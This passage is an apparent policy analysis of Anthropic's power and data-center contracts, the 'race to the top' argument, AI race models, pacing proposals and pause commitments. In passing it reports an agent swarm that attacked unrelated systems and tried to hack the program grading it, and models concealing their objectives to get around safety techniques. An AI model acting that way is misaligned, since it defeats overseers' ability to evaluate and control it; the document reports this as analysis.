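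The House moved in the same direction on September 16, when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) agrees that users of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they require, but objects to singling out data centers. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and did not expect the Senate to pass it before the midterm elections.

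OpenAI has given the most detail about arrangements with particular utilities, though it announced them as plans. In Wisconsin, its partners would pay a special electricity rate that covers all of the power infrastructure for their site. In Texas, its partner SB Energy plans to build generation and storage to supply most of the power for a campus in Milam County.

The arrangement in Michigan protects customers less. OpenAI's partners there would draw power from the utility DTE's existing plants and pay for new batteries. Batteries store electricity for the hours of highest demand but don't generate any, so the site will still leave less power for everyone else. OpenAI argues that other customers could benefit because the data center will help pay the fixed costs of the grid. That could well be true if DTE has spare generating capacity, but is much less likely if it soon has to replace the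 power the site uses.

Microsoft has signed contracts for 7.9 GW of new generation in the grid region that covers much of the Midwest, an amount it says is more than double what it currently uses there. The contracts are better evidence than a general promise, but new plants lower prices only once they are running.

Anthropic has been less specific. Its announcement names no sites, utilities or outside experts, and reports no payments. The company's best-documented step toward the new power generation it promised is its reported purchase of 1.7 GW of gas generators. These could supply most of the promised generation if the pledge applies directly to only 2 GW, but less than a third if it applies to 5.4 GW.

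Some of the generators won't be available for up to two years, and any site that opens on grid power before then could raise market prices. Even after the generators start, they will compete with other users for gas and pipeline space, as Anthropic warned its investors. Gas plants often set the market price of electricity, so more expensive gas can raise electricity bills far from any Anthropic data center. It can also raise gas heating bills, which Anthropic's pledge doesn't cover.

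## Whether the "race to the top" argument justifies building more

Anthropic promised to cover higher electricity bills only after Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar promises, so its promise is poor evidence that a careful developer leads its rivals. But Anthropic's "race to the top" claim is mainly about the safety of AI models. If the claim is true of model safety, supplying Anthropic with more electricity could make the whole industry safer. Otherwise, it would mostly strengthen one more competitor in a race that Anthropic considers dangerous.

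### The argument in Anthropic's own words

The argument starts from the belief that someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. A careful developer with frontier models can study real dangers, set standards that rivals copy and influence the law. To do that, it has to keep up with its rivals, which takes an enormous amount of computing power and the electricity to run it.

Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted and mocked the passage. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's history, treats the race to the top as a separate half of its founding thesis. A reader can accept one half without the other, since Anthropic might do valuable research at the frontier and still have no effect on how its rivals behave.

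Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defense of working at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, because a method that works on today's model may fail on the next. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with large models could prove it.

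Anthropic admitted that this creates a "difficult trade-off". Safety research on frontier models could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. At first Anthropic leaned toward caution. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

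The essay says little about why rivals would follow. In a note titled *Anthropic*, the researcher Andy Matuschak asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He also thought that the company's founders, funders and employees would have strong incentives to speed up, and that Anthropic needed to explain how it would resist those incentives.

By June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was claiming some success. He found it encouraging to see the company's peers "come around to the same positions", and proposed a law on testing frontier models. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also expected commercial competition to make it harder for companies to address the danger of AI systems acting on their own. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he wrote. If he is right, setting a good example for rivals won't be enough, and Anthropic's influence on lawmakers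 matters more.

Anthropic gave investors a more commercial version of the argument. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company told them it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

The strength of the argument for building also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Core views*, Anthropic considered three possibilities. If existing safety methods are nearly sufficient, a careful developer prevents few catastrophes, because few would have happened without it. If safety is difficult but achievable, frontier research could make a large difference, and the case for more computing is strongest. If safety is practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to prove it and help halt development, and a halt gets harder to achieve as every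 developer gains more computing. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it may be in this last situation until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

### What the extra computing is for

More power for Anthropic doesn't automatically mean more safety research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus describing its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, model development, customers and internal use. In Gan's scenario, a frontier developer puts 50% of its computing into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If Anthropic split its 15 GW of contracted capacity that way, safety research would get 0.75 GW and capability research 7.5 GW.

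Those shares are assumptions, and the split is less lopsided than it looks because customers pay for the research and safety researchers need capable models to study. But a developer that justifies its growth by safety could commit a fixed share of new computing to it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. Some researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic asked for 50 GW in *Build AI in America* but didn't offer to reserve any share for safety.

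### Power for Anthropic and power for every developer

Most of the power Anthropic wanted the government to speed up would go to other companies. Its estimate allowed about 10 GW for each of five leading American developers, so every gigawatt for Anthropic would come with about four for its rivals. Faster permits and easier grid connections would also be available to developers that care less about safety.

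Help that everyone receives could still improve Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. Its main cloud suppliers could put their own needs first in a shortage, so plentiful power may matter more to Anthropic than to companies that own their data centers. This argument was stronger in 2025, before Anthropic contracted for 15 GW without most of the federal help it had requested.

Anthropic's private contracts are easier to defend as a way to favor a careful developer. While Anthropic rents SpaceX's chips, Musk's AI company can't use them. When Anthropic buys a place in the queue for gas generators, another developer may have to wait. But Anthropic also pays SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month in rent, some of which could buy more chips. Over several years, a large new customer can increase the total supply of computing as well as its own share.

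### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

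A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets an amount that depends on its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ and enmity are both 1, and neither of the two teams knows how capable it or its rival is. Each team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.536. Its rival then has a reason to cut its own safety too.

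The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. If one team cut its safety level to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising it to 0.6 would also lower the expected payoff, to 0.243, because the team would win only 40.5% of the time. So neither team can do better by changing its level alone, although both would have been better off taking every precaution.

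If teams don't know their capabilities, the safety level is µ / (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Halving enmity in the example therefore removes the risk, while adding a third team raises it to 67%. The risk with two teams also rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak or only slightly ahead has more reason to compromise on safety.

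Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams weigh safety against winning in the same way, but Anthropic's argument is about a team that behaves differently. The table uses the same rules, with µ and enmity at 1 and capabilities unknown, but adds a careful team that takes every precaution whatever its rivals do.

| Teams in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |
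| Two ordinary teams and a careful one | 50% |
| One ordinary team and a careful one | 12% |
| One ordinary team and a careful one with a head start of 0.5 | 25% |

An ordinary team competing against a single careful team raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can get ahead with only a small cut in safety. This kind of race to the top lowers the chance of disaster to 12%, even though the ordinary team wins two-thirds of the time.

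The benefit almost disappears when the careful team joins two ordinary ones. The ordinary teams still have to beat each other, so they cut about as many corners as before. Anthropic's situation is closer to this one, because its founders left OpenAI to create an additional company, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all still racing. The replacement case applies only to the extent that Anthropic has taken researchers, investment, chips and customers that would otherwise have helped a less careful company.

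A moderate lead for the careful team makes things worse. If its head start equals half the range of capability, its rival drops back to a safety level of 0.5 to catch up, and the risk doubles to 25%. The lead has to be very large before the rival's chance of winning is too small to do much harm. At a head start of 1.5, the risk is about 5%.

### What cheaper computing does

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) can buy more computing, which they divide between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers its chance of causing a disaster.

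The effect of a lower price depends on how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Jensen and colleagues represent this with theta (θ), which is one measure of what AI researchers call the "safety tax". They use alpha (α) for how quickly safety improves with more computing, and beta (β) for how quickly performance does. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power (α − θβ).

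In one of their examples, alpha and beta are both 0.5. The table shows what happens to a developer that starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, doubles its computing power and keeps the same split between performance and safety.

| Safety tax (θ) | Change in the odds of safety | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 19% | 83% |
| 1 | None | 80% |
| 2 | Down 29% | 74% |

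Developers can also change the split when prices change, but the threshold stays the same. Jensen and colleagues found that, with identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely whenever theta is greater than alpha divided by beta. Faster permits for all developers have much the same effect as lower prices for all of them. So if the safety tax is high, the proposals in *Build AI in America* would increase the danger even if every developer spent more on safety.

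Nobody has a good estimate of the tax for frontier AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports one reason to think it is high. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". But Anthropic's models also increasingly do its safety research, so more computing could speed up that work too. Anthropic warned, however, that a misaligned model could undermine the research it performs.

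Cheap computing has a different effect when only one developer gets it. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. But they assume that the prize for winning is fixed. Frontier developers earn more from better models even when they are ahead, so a dominant developer might keep pushing to improve its models.

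Smaller subsidies are less reliable. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help a developer that believes safety is hard than one that believes it is easy, provided their beliefs are far enough apart. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more concerned than its rivals can backfire, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. This result would support giving Anthropic more power only if Anthropic were much more careful than OpenAI or Google, and perhaps far ahead of them. Jensen and colleagues tested these findings by computer at many selected values but didn't prove them for every case.

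### What the models leave out

Customers may pay extra for an AI system that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, and then a safer product helps a company win. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race leaves this out, since precautions in it only slow a team down. Jensen and colleagues allow for it with a low or negative safety tax, citing self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. If AI buyers also reward safety, rivals have a commercial reason to match Anthropic's precautions.

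Customers are much less likely to reward precautions against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, and adds that a company can lose customers to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

Regulators could do more than customers. If a law set a minimum safety level of 0.9 in the two-team example, both teams would choose exactly 0.9 and the risk would fall from 50% to 10%, even with no careful team in the race. This supports the part of Anthropic's argument about influencing the law. A frontier developer can tell legislators from experience that a rule is practical, and rivals would find that harder to dismiss than the same claim from an outsider. But the computing power it needs to be credible could be far less than it needs to lead the industry.

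Neither model includes the discoveries that Anthropic hopes to make at the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does include safety knowledge that builds up over time. In the paper's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 54%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

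The 75% figure is a judgment that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the exact numbers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with two companies. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, both companies may still race at full speed because each expects the other to. Frontier safety research may be valuable, but it doesn't end the race by itself.

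An experiment with people also provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep up, since it might be less careful if it fell behind. But any lead Anthropic gains puts another developer behind. Participants in a game also may not behave like companies with boards, lawyers and regulators.

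### Whether Anthropic has raised standards for building

If Anthropic's success raises standards, its rivals should be copying how it builds data centers as well as how it tests models. But Anthropic has given them little to copy on electricity bills, where it followed other companies, and even less on clean power, since it has bought gas generators instead.

The standard most relevant to AI catastrophe would require developers to test models or protect them from theft in return for government help. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure came close to this by offering federal sites to developers that would pay the full costs and bring enough clean power to match their use. Developers also had to meet security requirements and take part in evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. The Institute for Progress similarly proposed that developers accept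 strong security standards in exchange for federal help with permits and power.

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic requested the land and the faster permits but proposed no such duties for developers. It did want cybersecurity rules for imported power equipment, in case the equipment contained "backdoors". It also wanted developers to be free to use any energy source, which would have removed the Biden order's clean power condition. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, when he issued his own order on faster permits.

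Anthropic did ask for safety rules elsewhere in 2025, including a national requirement for developers to report how they manage catastrophic risks. There is a reasonable case for keeping these rules separate from conditions on the use of federal land, which a company could avoid by building on private land. A law for all frontier developers would apply wherever they build.

But the government has more bargaining power while a company still wants something from it. Because Anthropic asked for faster permits and a reporting requirement separately, the administration could accept the first without the second, and in July 2025 it did. Anthropic could have asked for both a general law and, in the meantime, conditions on federal help. That would have set a standard for its rivals while requiring little change from Anthropic, which says it already tests and protects its models.

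### What rivals copied, and why

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of frontier safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. Meta and xAI, which had shown less interest in catastrophic risk, released theirs in February 2025.

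Anthropic went first among the large developers, and the later policies shared its basic idea of setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had developed and promoted that idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. *Two Anthropics* suggests that the policies may be similar because of this kind of shared regulatory pressure rather than imitation. Anthropic probably made the pressure more effective by giving officials a working example to point to.

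The policies have also influenced the law. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Those developers can no longer stop publishing frameworks there just because a competitor has. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

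Publishing a safety policy is much easier than keeping to it under competitive pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well the measures work over time. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to TIME by saying that pausing alone would only change who led the race, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Both companies were adjusting to less careful rivals, whereas a race to the top is supposed to lead less careful companies to adopt the standards of more careful ones.

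The early policies also show how little size mattered. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it published its first policy. Much larger companies adopted similar policies within two years, long before Anthropic had 15 GW under contract. Anthropic needed good models to be taken seriously, and good models now cost far more to build. That supports buying enough computing power to stay near the frontier, but it doesn't show that more computing power brings more influence. Anthropic was far richer and had far more computing power when it weakened its policy in 2026 than when it wrote the first version.

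### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Critics think Anthropic has sped up the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the accusation that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe it would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Each release gave OpenAI and Google a stronger product to compete with.

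Anthropic's business plan adds to the concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company following that plan will use much of its new electricity to speed up AI development. Gan's race model also suggests that adding a lab makes every lab race harder, if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same.

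Anthropic's best reply is that competitors would use most of the same resources if it left the industry. When chips and power are scarce, OpenAI or Google can rent any computing that Anthropic gives up, so its departure might slow the industry only a little at first. The reply is less convincing over several years, because Anthropic's long contracts help finance new data centers. Its policy proposals would also help everyone build them, so it can't defend those proposals by arguing that the supply of power is fixed.

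Some critics may also underestimate the danger of leaving the frontier to companies that care less about safety. Without a more careful competitor, those companies would worry less about looking bad by comparison, and no frontier developer would tell legislators that stricter rules are practical. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. If Anthropic's research and influence lowered that chance by even one percentage point more than its participation in the race raised it, its presence would be very valuable. But nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that the first is larger.

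This reply also depends on Anthropic staying more careful than its rivals. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of its directors. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, which protects the company from investors who might want less focus on safety. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and he doubts that the trust works as a safety body. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the founders' judgment.

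Anthropic's other reply is about China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. This is a serious objection to the United States halting alone, but the country could build fewer power plants and still be ahead, because China's developers already have plenty of electricity and are short of advanced chips. Export controls, which Anthropic also supports, protect the US lead in chips more directly.

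The China argument also applies to every American developer, so it supports more electricity for xAI as much as for Anthropic. More electricity does little for American leadership if a foreign government can steal the finished model. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has good reason to support making security a condition of federal help, as the January 2025 order did.

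## Calling for slower AI development while contracting for more capacity

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. By about the end of that month, Anthropic had agreed to buy 1.7 GW of gas generators and had begun taking on $125.2 billion in rent for dedicated data centers.

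Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, then tried to hack the program grading its work. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

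In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly said that week that his company must set its pace based on safety rather than business pressure, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

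### What each proposal would limit

Both companies talk about "pacing" AI, a word that can cover very different restrictions. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work.

In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This would mostly limit releases. His September plan went further. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

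On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would, among other things, make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for itself, according to Parekh. If a new model can help its developer build a successor in 120 days, waiting 14 days first would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and waiting 90 days would lengthen it by at most 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

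Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

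Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes is probably right if each company judges its own safeguards, but the criticism is too harsh if someone independent judges them and can say no.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress toward such limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first main stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next word one chance in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give it one chance in four, for a perplexity of 4. "Loss" is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together. Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

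Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) was eager to work on shared measures and wanted to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

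Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that Kaplan's worry is justified. Ivanov estimates that the capabilities of models anyone can download still rose, at a fixed perplexity, about 52% as fast as those of the best such models. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity cap. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

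| Proposal | What it would limit | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release of dangerous models | Build and train models |
| Amodei, September | The rate at which capabilities improve | Keep training, at an agreed pace |
| Amodei, November 30 | Use of a new model to build the next one | Use it for AI research after a wait |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Capability relative to people | Pass each limit once safeguards are adequate |
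| Pachocki, November | Pretraining loss, along with other measures | Improve models in later training |
| Kaplan, December 4 | Self-improvement without human oversight | Improve models with oversight |

None of these is a limit on construction. A cap on loss might not even reduce demand for electricity, since developers could use the same computers for reinforcement learning and inference.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

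The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Companies that jointly delay better products might break it, even if the delay is for safety. Felstead examined this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A waiver would let companies discuss limits without the risk of being sued for it, but it wouldn't slow AI development by itself.

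How much the companies could discuss would depend on the waiver's wording. A waiver for comparing safety tests would leave them competing much as they do now, but one that covered release dates or the supply of computing could let them keep prices high and present this as caution. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei said he wanted. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

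Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's about the waiver. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and separate statements in favor of slowing down don't necessarily amount to one. Anthropic's purchases that month also make it harder to argue that the industry was already holding back supply.

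Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Pachocki's idea might avoid some of the legal risk because each company would adopt the limits on its own. But if several companies adopted identical limits after discussing them, a court could still treat that as an agreement.

### When Anthropic has promised to pause

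In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, long before it asked for a waiver, Anthropic first promised to pause training or delay release if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training while customers kept using existing models. It has since signed long contracts for capacity, which may affect its ability to keep that promise.

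The October 2024 version made more allowance for competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if safeguards were missing. TIME reported that it would instead delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under the February policy, a delay therefore depends on the leaders' judgment, partly about their competitors.

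Anthropic may already be close to meeting both conditions. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race, and Amodei's essays leave little doubt that he considers the risk serious. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend) and the security protecting it from theft. Rojas (2026) reports, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that Amodei presented the delay as holding the company to a higher standard and said no specific incident had caused it.

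Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders can't easily check that condition, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

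### Supporting a joint limit while still competing

On the most charitable reading, Anthropic's position is consistent. A fishing company can support a legal quota and still fish at full speed until regulators set one, because stopping alone would mostly leave more fish for its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a common rule also worked better than one careful team. Amodei makes this argument himself, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time without making them give up their commercial advantage.

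Building data centers is also compatible with restricting research. Anthropic said the computing from SpaceX would expand capacity for subscribers who had been complaining about usage limits (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turns this possibility into a proposal. Developers would report how they use their computing, independent auditors would check the reports, and developers would then move computing away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a developer keeps its data centers just as busy but cuts that research from 64% of its computing to 19%. It raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%.

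They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

A cap on the share of computing used for capability research works less well when total computing is growing quickly. On the schedule Parekh reported, Anthropic would have about 5 GW running at the end of 2026 and 15 GW in 2028. If it used 64% of its 2026 capacity for capability research, it would be using 3.2 GW. A 15% cap in 2028 would still allow 2.25 GW, and newer chips would get more computing out of each gigawatt. Anthropic could therefore obey a strict cap in 2028 and still do more capability research than in 2026. A limit on the total would prevent that, but it would also make some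 of the new capacity harder to justify.

Serving users is also difficult to separate from advancing AI. When a model helps design its successor, it does much of that work through inference, on the same kinds of chips used to answer customers' questions. Because Anthropic can move its computing between the two, a data center built for subscribers could, without audits, speed up the AI-assisted development that worries Amodei.

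Some safety researchers think Anthropic's position is consistent but wrong. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States can't slow down for that long without a deal that includes China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate.

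### What a six-month halt would cost

Even if Anthropic wants to slow down, its contracts and new shareholders may make that harder. For example, at the reported price of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would owe $7.5 billion over six months for its first SpaceX lease. All of its SpaceX deals together could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029. If the amount beyond the first lease is spread evenly from November 2026, the six-month bill rises to about $18 billion.

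The table assumes that Anthropic can't cancel or suspend its payments. It also assumes that 64% of the chips are used to develop new models, as in Larsen and Dean's example. Anthropic hasn't published that share for these sites.

| During a six-month halt | First SpaceX lease | All SpaceX deals |
|---|---|---|
| Rent due in any case | $7.5 billion | About $18 billion |
| Rent for idle chips if all use stops | $7.5 billion | About $18 billion |
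| Rent for idle chips if only new training stops and nothing replaces it | $4.8 billion | About $11 billion |
| Rent for idle chips if only new training stops and customers use the spare computing | Close to zero | Close to zero |

If only training stopped, Anthropic could sell the spare computing capacity to customers who have been asking for more, and might even earn more for a few months. It would lose the sales that normally cover the rent on that capacity only if all use stopped, which none of the companies' proposals would require. The fixed payments alone are therefore a weak excuse for refusing to slow research.

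Several contract terms could change these figures. A right to cancel on 90 days' notice would limit the bill for the first lease to $3.75 billion. A right to sublet would let Anthropic recover some of the rent, though subletting might help a less careful developer. A clause suspending payments when a government orders a halt would protect Anthropic in that case but not during a voluntary pause. News reports on the SpaceX lease include its price and length but little about terms like these.

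Across all its contracts, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first year, or about $35 billion for six months if the payments are even. It raised around $81 billion from its share sale in November, so it could probably survive a short halt. A long one would be much harder, especially once payments begin on the leases that haven't started yet. Anthropic is counting on large future sales to cover its payments, and it will need to keep its models competitive to make those sales. That gives it a reason to keep training even though the contracts don't require it to.

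The evidence on shareholders is weaker. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. But both steps were small, and one morning's trading can't show how investors would react to a year without new models. The founders also control enough votes to resist shareholders on most matters, but those votes don't release the company from rent it owes.

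### Whether the talk is mainly about reputation

Critics suspect that talk of slowing down is mostly a way to look responsible. Karpf pointed out in his newsletter that Amodei was "very concerned about all this" but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also objected to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to their supervisors under threat of serious government penalties. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

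A reputation for caution is valuable to Anthropic. Nolan reports that its prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. The company chose a 14-day wait while recommending a legal minimum at least four times as long. It may reasonably fear falling behind if it adopts the longer wait alone, but the shorter one requires little sacrifice.

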